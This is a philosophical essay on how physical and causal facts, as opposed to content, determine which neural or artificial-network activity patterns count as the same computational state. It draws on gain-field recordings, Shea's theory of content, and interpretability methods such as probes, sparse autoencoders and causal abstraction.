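Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, doubts that brain signals are medium-independent. A medium-independent code needs a sharp line between the physical properties that belong to the code and those that don't. Engineers draw that line in a digital computer. Most of the machine's physical properties do no information processing, and it uses energy to keep them from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages. Brains operate under strict energy limits, so Chirimuuta expects evolution to have avoided this use of energy by using whatever properties nerve tissue offers.

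Chirimuuta's analogy is a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside convey messages. One way to send the messages is to build paths with electric fences, so that the sheep can stand only where the code requires. The fences use materials and energy, but any object that could move along the paths could replace the sheep. The other way is to let the sheep roam and gradually develop a convention for reading their natural movements. This uses fewer resources and conveys more, but goats would move differently, so replacing the sheep with goats would change the messages. The sheep's positions depend on the terrain, the weather and their hunger, and Chirimuuta concludes that there is no clear line between relevant and irrelevant properties. She thinks the same is true of the brain, where any description that omits some physical properties will leave out part of the code.

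Neal Anderson and Piccinini reply that Chirimuuta has shown only that the implementation depends on its medium, which is true of every implementation. Silicon also limits how fast a computation runs and how much heat it produces. They think many properties of the nervous system support its computations without taking part in them, as a fan does in a computer. Engineers who build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, are trying to run the brain's computations in another material. Anderson and Piccinini say that Chirimuuta hasn't explained why evolution could not have produced computations that would also run in other materials.

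Williams's distinction helps explain why this reply seems not to address Chirimuuta's objection. "Medium-independent" can apply to a formal description that mentions no material, such as a table for a Turing machine, or to an account of a particular mechanism that omits some of its physical details. Williams connects the first sense with implementation and the second with the question of which systems compute. Anderson and Piccinini rely mainly on the first when they say that a computation is a procedure for solving mathematical problems and so doesn't depend on any material. Chirimuuta is asking which details of a living brain scientists can omit. In answer to Williams, Anderson and Piccinini say that one can omit the materials and forces from a physical description and check whether what remains fits a mathematical definition of a computation. But this works only if the omitted details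 didn't matter, which Chirimuuta disputes.

Chirimuuta's analogy doesn't establish that every detail matters. Hunger and weather affect where the sheep stand, but a person who reads only their positions can ignore the colour of their fleece. A factor can influence a signal without being part of it. The locust's nervous system is an evolved example, since the duration of the LGMD's spikes makes no difference to when its firing peaks. Her argument is stronger when applied to the receiver. In a brain, the receiver is also living tissue affected by heat and chemistry, so which properties of a spike train make a difference may change from one hour to the next.

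Neurotransmitters, the molecules that carry signals between neurons, might also be vehicles of computation. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) points out that nobody has ruled this out. If some neurotransmitters are vehicles, it suggests, then either some cognitive operations aren't computations, or existing mathematical theories of computation don't literally describe the brain, or some neural computations depend on their medium.

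Piccinini and Bahar already include neurotransmitters and hormones among the brain's vehicles. Including them would tie neural computation to its chemistry only if the particular molecule mattered. If a receiving cell responds only to how much of a transmitter arrives and when, another molecule could have the same effect. Even the difference between two transmitters might amount to a difference between two channels, which a machine could reproduce with two wires. A list of only voltages and spikes may still be too short, but we could add other vehicles to it without mentioning content.

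### Functions that ignore the material

Even mechanists don't think physical description is enough. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, argues that we can't find a system's computational rule from its causal operations unless we know which of them matter. On the mechanistic account, the system's function determines which ones do.

Coelho Mollo sees a tension between biological function and medium independence. A part has a biological function because of what it does, or did, for the organism, and what it can do depends on what it is made of. But a vehicle is medium-independent when its material doesn't matter, so it is hard to see how natural selection could give a brain the function of processing such vehicles.

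He rejects the obvious solutions. If the function is only to transform physical quantities in a regular way, then cell membranes and thermometers compute. If it is to transform particular quantities, such as voltages in silicon, then an electronic machine and a hydraulic one can never perform the same computation. And if mechanists give up functions, they lose their explanation of how a computer can make a mistake.

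Coelho Mollo's solution is easier to accept for computers than for brains. Designers start from a plan that specifies logic gates and memory, then choose materials that can carry it out, so the function they give the machine doesn't depend on the material. For brains, he appeals to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on a pattern of causal relations and not on what the parts are made of. A brain made of another material but with the same pattern would help the animal in the same way, so the brain gets its function from the pattern.

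Coelho Mollo acknowledges that his solution is only as plausible as functionalism, and he makes an exception for differences in speed and size that affect the animal's survival. That exception may be broad. The LGMD's response already lags slightly behind the image, and a material that tripled the delay would preserve the pattern of causes but might get the locust eaten. If Chirimuuta is right about energy, the amount a brain uses also matters to natural selection. Function therefore picks out the relevant physical properties less neatly than the mechanistic account suggests, though none of this gives content a role.

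### What an electrode leaves open

Function, or something else, has to make a selection because physical measurements allow many ways of grouping the same activity. Suppose that an electrode records three spike trains, each lasting 100 milliseconds:

- **Train A:** spikes at 5, 10, 15 and 20 milliseconds
- **Train B:** spikes at 10, 35, 60 and 85 milliseconds
- **Train C:** spikes at 12, 33, 62 and 88 milliseconds

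Whether these are the same signal depends on the length of the window in which we count spikes.

| Window | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | All three have a rate of 40 spikes per second |
| 25 milliseconds | B and C are the same, with one spike in each window; A has all four in the first |
| 5 milliseconds | All three are different |

Every row uses only physical terms, and nothing in the recording favours one of them.

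The cell that receives the spikes can determine which time window to use. Suppose each spike raises that cell's voltage by 5 millivolts, the effect decays to about 37 per cent after 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires if its voltage rises by 8 millivolts. The four quick spikes of train A raise the voltage by 11 millivolts. Trains B and C never raise it by more than 6, because most of each spike's effect has gone before the next arrives. The cell therefore fires only for A, which is the same division that the 25-millisecond window gives. If the decay took 100 milliseconds instead, all three trains would make the cell fire. This cell's membrane thus sets both a window and a threshold, and a physiologist could measure both without knowing whether the signal was about bats or light.

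But a neuron usually sends its spikes to many cells. If one target has the fast membrane and another the slow one, trains A and B are different signals to the first and the same signal to the second. The correct division of the neuron's activity into vehicles then depends on the target. A second difficulty is that the receiving cell also produces spikes, which need grouping in turn. Tracing the signal onwards eventually leads to muscles and behaviour. In the moth, we could make the sound gradually louder and note the spike frequency at which steering gives way to erratic flight. This would give a threshold that matters to the animal, but the threshold might belong to a later cell and not to the hearing organ.

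The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes the same facts in terms of content. Patterns of activity that differ in detail can affect later neurons in the same way, and the article defines a pattern's content as the meaning those neurons interpret it as having. On this definition, content always groups patterns as the receiving neurons do, so it can't settle any question that the neurons' responses don't already settle.

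The case for needing content is stronger when deciding which variation is noise. The time of the LGMD's peak varied even between repetitions of the same approach, and calling this variation noise means counting all the responses as one signal. A natural justification is that they were responses to the same thing. This requires only that the stimulus was the same, which is a fact about what caused the responses, even though it sounds like an appeal to content.

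The effect on the next cell doesn't always distinguish noise from signal. Suppose a random fluctuation in the moth's hearing organ briefly pushes the spike frequency over the threshold, and the moth folds its wings with no bat nearby. Judged by its effect, the fluctuation belongs with the response to a loud bat. Yet biologists would want to say that something went wrong, and a record of voltages and firing rates doesn't include a standard for error. A defender of content will say that the burst falsely represented a bat as nearby. A mechanist can say that the circuit has the function of triggering erratic flight when a bat is close, and that this time it failed to perform that function correctly. Both explanations need more than voltages and rates, but the mechanist's doesn't need content.

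### Whether content is too uncertain to use

The practical complaint is right that philosophers disagree about content, but many of their disagreements make no difference to the vehicles. Whether the moth's spike frequency represents the closeness of the bat or the loudness of its cry, a researcher will record the same spikes and look for the same threshold. The locust is a harder case because the rival contents fit different parts of the LGMD's burst. A researcher who needed to identify the vehicle by its content would have to know which content was correct.

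Piccinini, the leading opponent of the semantic account, argues in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that neuroscientists routinely observe, measure and manipulate representations. He means internal states that vary with something outside the animal, are causally connected to it, can occur in its absence and can guide behaviour. His objection to the semantic account is that computing doesn't require representations, and so doesn't require content.

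Tests of this kind depend on the choice of vehicle, though. To find out whether a firing rate varies with a bat's distance, a researcher must first choose a time window for counting spikes. Researchers can try many windows and keep the one that gives the closest match, which is a practical way of using a suspected content to look for a vehicle. But the window that best predicts distance may not be the one that the moth's own neurons use.

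The physical method is also hard to apply, because finding out how the next cell treats a signal requires recording from that cell too, and the signal may go to many others. Presenting a stimulus and recording one neuron is much easier, so researchers often have a rough idea of what a signal is about long before they know what it does. Content is therefore a reasonable place to start, provided that researchers are willing to revise their account of the vehicle as they learn more about the receiving cells.

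The uncertainty is a bigger problem for Maley than for someone who uses content only as a guide. He says evidence could refute the claim that brains compute, but he also acknowledges that researchers disagree about what counts as a representation. On his criterion, two biologists could agree about all of the moth's spikes and wing movements and still disagree about whether it had computed anything.

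## Neural populations whose activity patterns are grouped by what they represent

The candidate vehicles in the moth and the locust were the spike trains of single cells. In much of the monkey's brain, the candidate is a pattern of activity across many cells, and exactly the same pattern hardly ever recurs. Neuroscientists still say that quite different patterns represent the same thing. The semantic account looks most natural here, because such patterns seem to be alike in what they represent.

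The best-known case comes from the posterior parietal cortex. When a monkey moves its eyes, the image of a stationary piece of fruit slides across its retinas. To reach for the fruit, the monkey needs to know where it is relative to its head or body, which it can't work out from the retinal image alone. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex often have normal visual fields but can't reach accurately for what they see.

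### Cells that combine the retina with the direction of gaze

Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe recordings from one part of this region, area 7a. The monkey's head stayed still while it looked at a small spot. The experimenters first found where on the retina a flash of light drove a cell most strongly. They then flashed the light at that same place on the retina while the monkey looked in each of nine directions. One cell fired strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The effect persisted in darkness, so it didn't come from the background moving across the retina.

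The region of the retina to which a cell responded stayed the same when the eyes moved. Only the strength of the response changed, so Andersen and Zipser described the firing rate, A, as a product:

A = G(e) × W(r)

W is a bump-shaped response to the light's position on the retina, r. G is a gain factor that varies with eye position, e. In 16 of the 87 cells mapped in full, the gain of the response to the flash did not vary with gaze. In about 55 per cent of the others, G was a tilted plane or close to one, rising steadily as the eyes turned in one direction.

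The target's position relative to the head is r + e, where r is its position relative to the centre of gaze and e is how many degrees to the right the monkey is looking. Four invented cells show how a population can signal this sum when no single cell does. Cells A and B respond most to a target at the centre of gaze, and C and D to a target 20 degrees to the right of it. Each cell's response falls to half its maximum when the target is 20 degrees from the cell's preferred position, and to a sixteenth at 40 degrees. The gain is 40 + e spikes per second for A and C, and 40 − e for B and D.

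| Direction of gaze | Target relative to gaze | Target relative to head | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 20° right | straight ahead | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| straight ahead | centre | straight ahead | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 20° right | centre | 20° right | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| straight ahead | 40° right | 40° right | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 20 |

In the first two rows the target is straight ahead of the monkey's head, but A, B and D each fire at different rates in the two rows. C fires at 20 in both, but it also fires at 20 when the target is 40 degrees to the right. The four rates together determine the target's position relative to the head. The direction of gaze is 40 × (A − B)/(A + B), and the target's position relative to gaze is 10 × (1 + log₂((C + D)/(A + B))). In the first row these are −20 and 20, which add up to zero, or straight ahead.

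Andersen and Zipser never found a cell that responded to a place relative to the head wherever the monkey looked, and concluded that the code was spread over the population. *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas* reports that later experiments found such cells in other parietal areas, so the population code is not the only one the brain uses.

We can group the patterns in the table in three ways. Sorting by the target's position relative to the head puts the first two rows together, sorting by its position relative to gaze puts the second and third together, and sorting by gaze puts the second and fourth together. Each sorting counts different patterns as the same state, so the three differ in more than their labels.

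### A network that learned the same trick

David Zipser and Richard Andersen also trained an artificial network to do what they thought area 7a helps to do. Its inputs were a 10-by-10 grid of units for the position of the light on the retina and four units for the position of the eyes. Its output units had to indicate the light's position relative to the head. A layer of "hidden" units connected the inputs to the outputs. Each hidden unit added up its weighted inputs and converted the sum into an output along an S-shaped curve. The weights started at random values, and after each example, back-propagation adjusted every weight to reduce the difference between the output and the correct answer. After about 1,000 examples, the typical error was smaller than the 8-degree spacing of the input grid.

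Although nobody had specified what the hidden units should do, they developed receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina and whose gain varied roughly linearly with gaze angle. Many of the fields were large and oddly shaped, like those in the monkey. The network also reproduced several of the ways real cells' background firing changes with gaze.

At the lower end of the S-shaped response curve, where it becomes steeper, extra input from the eye-position units increases the effect of each visual input, even though no unit multiplies its inputs. The locust's LGMD neuron may use a similar steepening when it converts voltage into spikes.

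The match was only partial, since the network didn't produce gains that peaked at one direction of gaze, which Andersen and Zipser found in about 22 per cent of recorded cells. The cells' most complicated receptive fields resembled those of the untrained network, so learning the task doesn't explain them. Zipser says in *Modeling Cortical Computation* that the hidden units accounted for about half the neurons in the area. The brain is also unlikely to learn by back-propagation, but Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan obtained similar units with a reward-based rule in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*.

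Different hidden patterns in the trained network can lead to the same output, and so can be grouped by the output they produce. Content helped shape this grouping, because the experimenters corrected the network during training according to where the target was. Once training was over, the weights alone determined which hidden patterns had the same effect. Someone who found the network without its labels could work out the grouping by feeding in patterns and comparing the outputs.

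### Grush's question

In 2001 the philosopher Rick Grush asked what makes research of this kind a study of computation. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* explains the problem using a definition that Patricia Churchland, Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski gave in 1990, which says that a physical system computes a function if its inputs and outputs map onto the function's arguments and values. But the planets also satisfy this definition, as do countless other things a computer can simulate.

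Grush answers by distinguishing two kinds of semantics. In *a-semantics* (algorithm semantics), a signal stands for a quantity in a mathematical description. The firing rate of a parietal cell stands for the value of G × W in this sense, just as the position of Mars stands for a number in Kepler's equations. In *e-semantics* (environmental semantics), a signal stands for something in the world, such as the place where a light has appeared. Grush thinks that only e-semantics can distinguish a brain that computes from a planet whose motion merely fits an equation. He also argues that neither of the two leading kinds of theory of content can determine which signals have e-semantics. NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?* illustrates one of his objections with a coffee mug, whose surface temperature carries information about the room but presumably doesn't represent it.

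*On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* objects that e-semantics assumes the relevant categories already exist in the environment. Brown things share no distinguishing physical property, and what unites them depends partly on the visual system of the animal that sees them. The objection has less force for the parietal cells, because a target's position relative to a monkey's head is a geometrical fact, even if it matters mainly to the monkey.

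Grush asks which systems compute, and e-semantics could answer that without settling which firing patterns are the same state. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, uses Zipser and Andersen's network to connect the two questions. A physiologist could trace every electrical step from the input cells to the output cells and still not know why the output is about the target's location and not, say, its colour. Shagrir argues that this is because the relation between the signals mirrors a relation in the world. The target's position relative to the head depends on its retinal position and the position of the eyes, and the output signal depends in a corresponding way on the signals for those two positions.

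This explains well why the network's success is not accidental. But Shagrir also writes that neuroscientists' talk of encoding may refer to little more than causal relations between stimuli and responses. If so, opponents of the semantic account can accept the whole explanation. They can also point out that the mirroring holds between signals that somebody has already sorted.

### Shea's blobs and the dots on the screen

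Nicholas Shea argues that how activity patterns are grouped depends partly on what lies outside the system. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), he imagines a device that takes two panels of blobs as input. It cuts each blob into as many parts as there are blobs in the other panel, then merges each piece from one panel with a piece from the other.

Suppose the first panel has two blobs with areas of 6 and 12, and the second has three with areas of 3, 6 and 9. The device turns each panel into six pieces and merges them in pairs, which gives six blobs with a total area of 36. It has multiplied the number of blobs, 2 × 3, and added their areas, 18 + 18. A teacher could use it to demonstrate multiplication, and a printer could use it to estimate how much ink two designs need. The teacher would treat a blob of area 6 and a blob of area 7 as the same vehicle, while the printer would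 treat them as different and ignore the boundaries between blobs.

Shea thinks that both ways of sorting use real physical properties of the device and that the task determines which way counts, so the surroundings don't create the vehicles. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he also distinguishes a vehicle from its *syntactic type*. The letters "barn" are one vehicle, but Swedish readers process them differently from English readers and take them to mean "child". States belong to the same syntactic type if the system processes them in the same way, which guarantees that they have the same content. Shea says explicitly that he isn't assuming a semantic account of computation, so his claim is about what bears content, not what it takes to compute.

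His account of an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) applies this to a neural population. Macaques watched a cloud of red and green dots, some drifting left and others right. A cue at the bottom of the screen told them whether to judge the main colour or the main direction, and it could change from one trial to the next. They answered by moving their eyes to a red circle on one side or a green circle on the other. Recordings and a model suggested that activity in the prefrontal cortex varied along two dimensions, one for colour and one for motion, and that the cue selected which of them drove the choice. If the red circle is on the left, the correct eye movements are:

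| Main colour and direction of dots | Colour task | Motion task |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left | left | left |
| Red, right | left | right |
| Green, left | right | left |
| Green, right | right | right |

Shea simplifies the population to four types of pattern, one for each row. The monkeys learned the task by earning juice, and the content of a pattern is the fact whose correlation with it most directly explains how they earned it. In the first row, the content is that most dots are red and most are moving left. Correlations with activity in the sensory cortex don't qualify, because they explain the juice only when combined with further facts about how that activity relates to the dots. Shea admits that "most dots are red" and "the surface in the middle of the screen is mostly red" are equally good candidates for the content, and he thinks a theory should leave that open. The patterns are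 grouped the same way on either reading.

### Grouping by effect

A critic could get the same four types without mentioning dots, by counting two patterns as the same state if the cells that receive them respond in the same way. We would then work out the patterns' content afterwards. The patterns for "red, left" and "red, right" lead to the same eye movement in the colour task but to different ones in the motion task. If we count effects under both cues, all four types are distinct. This is in effect Kanai and Ma's test for logic gates, which compares outputs under every possible sequence of later inputs.

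The two views may disagree about a single trial. Once the cue has selected colour, the difference between left and right has little or no effect on the choice. A critic who considers only actual effects would then count two of the patterns as one. Shea keeps them apart, because the activity still carries the motion information, which would have mattered under the other cue. But the critic can also appeal to how the circuit would respond under the other cue.

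In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan extends her view that content is a gloss to cover Shea's account. She argues that Shea reaches a determinate content only by considering what is useful for explanation. She also argues that the facts he uses to fix content can explain behaviour by themselves. Shea lists this argument among the most challenging points raised by reviewers. None of those facts seems to have to be about content for the grouping to work. The circuit's processing, the correlations with the dots and the history of juice rewards together seem to be enough.

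As with single spike trains, grouping patterns by their effect gives different answers for different receiving cells. In the parietal example, a cell that added the rates of A and B would get 80 in both the second and third rows, so it would respond the same way to those two patterns. A cell that subtracted B from A would get 0 in the second and fourth rows and group those instead. The first cell sorts patterns by the target's position relative to gaze, and the second sorts them by the direction of gaze.

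### How researchers decide that two patterns are equivalent

Recent neuroscience uses several standards of equivalence, and they sometimes give different groupings. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the representation of a signal as the set of all patterns from which a given readout method recovers that signal. With the formulas above as the readout, the first two rows both yield "straight ahead", so they belong to one set. This grouping is exact, but it depends on the readout, and an experimenter can choose a readout that no neuron uses.

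*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes decoders, programs trained to predict the type of trial from the activity of one brain region. Their accuracy stopped improving after about ten dimensions, often far fewer, and with only three dimensions the linear decoders slightly outperformed the more complex ones. The study suggests that one region might pass weighted sums of its cells' activity to another. If so, any two patterns with the same few sums would be the same signal to the receiving region, however much the activity of individual cells differed. But, as with the face cells, a decoder's success doesn't show that the brain uses the information in that form.

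*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) tested standard scores for comparing neural populations on recordings from the retina and visual cortex. About 5 per cent of the neurons, chosen for the information they carried, were enough to bring all the scores close to their maximum. Nearly all the scores were also about as high for cells spread across the whole range of response types as for cells clustered in a few parts of it. The scores therefore reveal little about how functions are divided among individual neurons.

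*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) sets a stricter standard: two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Cells A to D would then be equivalent to a pair of cells that directly encoded the direction of gaze and the target's retinal position, since either set of rates can be calculated from the other. But a cell built to receive one set would not respond correctly to the other.

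Populations that carry the same kinds of information can affect behaviour differently depending on how they arrange it. *Linking neural population formatting to function* compares MT, a visual area that responds to motion, with part of the prefrontal cortex. When choices depended on both motion and reward, both areas carried information about both, but they arranged it differently. Electrically stimulating the two areas changed behaviour in qualitatively different ways, as a model based only on the arrangement had predicted. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* reports that activity outside the dimensions that encode the task can also influence a decision, so someone who looked only for patterns with obvious content would miss this activity.

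Gain fields raise the same issue on a larger scale. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* describes them as widespread and perhaps ubiquitous in the visual areas of the cortex. A suitable decoder might therefore recover a target's position relative to the head from many places in the brain, including some where the brain doesn't use that information.

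### An experiment that would separate the two readings

To compare grouping by content with grouping by effect, an experimenter would need to produce firing patterns directly instead of waiting for the world to cause them. For the parietal cells, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Record the cells, and an area that receives their output, while a monkey reaches for targets from several directions of gaze.
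2. Pick out pairs of unlike patterns that accompany the same target position relative to the head, as in the first two rows of the table. Also look for patterns that accompany different positions but produce the same response in the receiving area.
3. In the dark, with no target, use light to make the cells fire in each of these patterns while the monkey looks in the direction that went with it. Record the receiving area and see where the monkey reaches.

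When two different activity patterns accompany the same position, grouping them by what they accompany makes them one state. Grouping them by their effects also makes them one state if they produce the same response and the same reach, but two if they produce different ones.

Much of the technology for the parietal experiment exists, at least in mice. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports using light to activate more than 1,000 chosen groups of cells in the visual cortex of 15 mice, without a visual stimulus, while recording about 1,400 cells per session. The recordings covered neighbouring cells in the same area, so the experiment would also require recording from a second area.

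Eye movements may already provide a rough version of this test. According to *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping*, recent experiments found that the gains in one parietal area don't reflect a new eye position until about 150 milliseconds after the movement, although another study extracted earlier signals. Suppose a monkey shifts its gaze from 20 degrees left to straight ahead, and a target is at the new centre of gaze. During such a delay, the monkey would have the pattern that normally goes with a target 20 degrees to the left. Grouping patterns by what is present at that moment would put this one with those for "straight ahead", while grouping them by their effects would put it with those for "20 degrees left". Most philosophers who believe in neural content would also put it with "20 degrees left", because they would say it misrepresents the target's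 location.

The experiment would therefore count mainly against anyone who sorts patterns by their current correlations. It wouldn't refute Shea, who already requires states of one type to undergo the same processing. He and the critic can disagree when the receiving cells draw distinctions that don't matter to the task. Suppose a monkey gets juice for reaching in the correct direction, however fast it moves, and one pattern produces a fast reach to the left while another produces a slow one. The motor centres treat the patterns differently, so the critic counts two states, but Shea could count one because speed doesn't affect whether the monkey gets juice.

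Further recording would not decide between them, since they agree about the firing, the reaches and the rewards. Shea is right that something outside the brain supports the coarser grouping, but that is the rule for giving out juice, which the experimenter can state without saying what any pattern represents.

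## Finding the vehicles in a trained artificial network

The experiment on parietal cells would require scientists to create exact firing patterns in a living brain while recording from the cells downstream. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in artificial networks. They can read every number inside a network as it runs, change any of them, run the network again on the same input and compare the answers. If physical and causal facts are enough to identify the vehicles of a computation, that should be easiest to show in these networks.

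### What the chip's designers settle

The units of a modern network work much like those in Zipser and Andersen's. A unit's activation is the number it passes on to the next layer. A chip stores each activation as a row of bits, and each bit as a physical state such as a voltage. Engineers chose which voltages count as 1 and which row of bits stands for which number.

One common number format has 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. In this format, 0011111111000000 stands for 1.5. Read as an ordinary binary whole number, the same bits would be 16,320, but that reading doesn't fit how the circuits work. When a multiplier for this format receives these bits as both inputs, it outputs 0100000000010000, which stands for 2.25, the square of 1.5. As a whole number, that output is 16,400, far less than the square of 16,320.

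At this level, engineers can specify which voltages are the same state and which number each row of bits stands for. In a hypothetical case from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. She points to a unit in the middle of the network that output 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own. Its engineers could show her the voltages that encode 13,483 and the weights that produced it, but not whether that activation, or some pattern spread over many units, is a state of the computation that assesses credit. With different training examples, the same initial program could have learned to evaluate political affiliation, using the same conventions for voltages and bits.

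The hardware determines the vehicles of the arithmetic, but not those of the task the network has learned. Some early researchers treated finding the task's vehicles as a problem of grouping. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) took a network that reads its input step by step and sorted its internal patterns into states. They described the network as an automaton that moves between those states. Patterns within one state differ numerically, so the arithmetic alone doesn't group them.

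### Two units and two directions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only when both are true. The two units between input and output have these activations:

unit 1 = 0.94a − 0.34b

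unit 2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers "true" when the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

| a, b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer | Position along direction 1 | Position along direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true | 1 | 1 |

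Both units respond to both inputs. But if we plot unit 1's activation horizontally and unit 2's vertically, switching a on always moves the point 0.94 right and 0.34 up, and switching b on always moves it 0.34 left and 0.94 up. These two movements are at right angles, and together they are the axes of the graph rotated by 20 degrees. The position along the first is 0.94 × unit 1 + 0.34 × unit 2, which equals a. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that networks store features in this way, as directions that may involve many units.

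We can now describe the network using either its units or directions. The first description is that it answers "true" when unit 1 plus unit 2 exceeds 1.8. The second is that it answers "true" when 1.28 times the position along direction 1 plus 0.60 times the position along direction 2 exceeds 1.8. Both descriptions give the right answer for every input, and we can translate either into the other without loss.

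Recording unit 1 alone would not identify the vehicle for a. Its activation is above 0.3 exactly when a is true, but nothing in the network applies that threshold, and the output unit adds the raw activation, including the part that comes from b. The output unit also gives no reason to prefer the directions, since it receives only the sum. The reason to prefer them is that, upstream, each input moves the activation pattern along one direction only. This causal fact would hold even if a and b stood for nothing.

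### Where content enters the search

Nobody knows the directions in advance in a network with thousands of units per layer. Researchers can look for them by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations. For the two-unit network, a researcher would label each pattern by whether *a* was true and fit a weight to each unit. The fitted weights would be 0.94 and 0.34, which is direction 1. Content enters at the start, through the labels, so a probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A flexible enough probe may also memorise the labels and find structure that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers argued for years about how complex a probe may be and never settled it.

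A *sparse autoencoder* works in the opposite order, finding features before anyone assigns them content. It is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, each with its own direction, while using only a few features at a time. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the text that activates each feature and names the feature, for example "adverbs that express frequency". If training produced the same features every time, researchers would have found vehicles without relying on content.

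The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting values and its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, the pair shared only 30 per cent of their features. For a much smaller model the figure was 42 per cent, and after nine runs about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in no other. Many of the unshared features had good descriptive labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

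Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses. This goes further than Egan, who thinks convenience affects which contents scientists assign but treats the vehicles as real. If Paulo and Belrose are right, convenience also affects the choice of vehicles.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a reason to be less pessimistic. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions. They also lay in roughly the same subspace of the model's activations in every run, though their individual directions differed.

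If activation patterns spread evenly over a plane, many pairs of directions describe them about equally well, and the autoencoder's starting values determine which pair it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which shared one plane. Across training runs, the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible.

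In their other control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the features were now unstable, but a language model could still give many of them names that scored well. A convincing name is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a unit of the network's computation, which is a problem for using content to identify the vehicles.

### Changing the activations

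Probes and autoencoders describe activations without showing what the network does with them, so researchers also intervene. They set some activations to zero, or replace them with the same units' activations on a different input, and see whether the network's answer changes. They use content to choose which inputs to compare and which answers to watch for.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much the choice of intervention matters. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the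 preference. The units had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. From the zeroing results alone, many researchers would have concluded that the units carried information about capitals.

Knowing what the questions were about helped Yavuz choose a good control, but anyone could compare the activations and find that they barely vary between questions.

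An intervention can also create a pattern that the network never produces on its own. In the two-unit network, copying unit 1's activation for the input 1, 1 into the pattern for 0, 1 gives 0.60 and 0.94, which is not in the table. Copying the position along direction 1 instead gives 0.60 and 1.28, the normal pattern for 1, 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single activations will eventually produce patterns outside the natural range, for almost any shape that range might have. It also reports unnatural patterns from three popular methods. These patterns are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. If they activate a normally idle pathway, they are misleading, because the answer may change as the researcher predicted but for a different reason.

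### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

*Causal abstraction* turns such interventions into a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, and then changes both in matching ways. If τ is the translation from network states to algorithm states, then for every permitted change i,

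τ(the network after i) = the algorithm after τ(i).

An algorithm for the two-unit network might store a in one variable and b in another and answer "true" if both are true. If we run it on 0, 1 but replace its first variable with the value from 1, 1, it answers "true". If unit 1 is the vehicle of the first variable, the network should do the same when we replace unit 1's activation, −0.34, with 0.60. The sum becomes 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers "false" and fails the test.

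There are 16 such combinations, because units 1 and 2 can each take their activation from any of the four inputs. By my count, this is the only one that fails. Directions 1 and 2 pass all 16, but so does a pair of directions turned by 22 degrees instead of 20, because there is a small margin between the sums and 1.8. The test therefore rules out the units but leaves a narrow range of directions.

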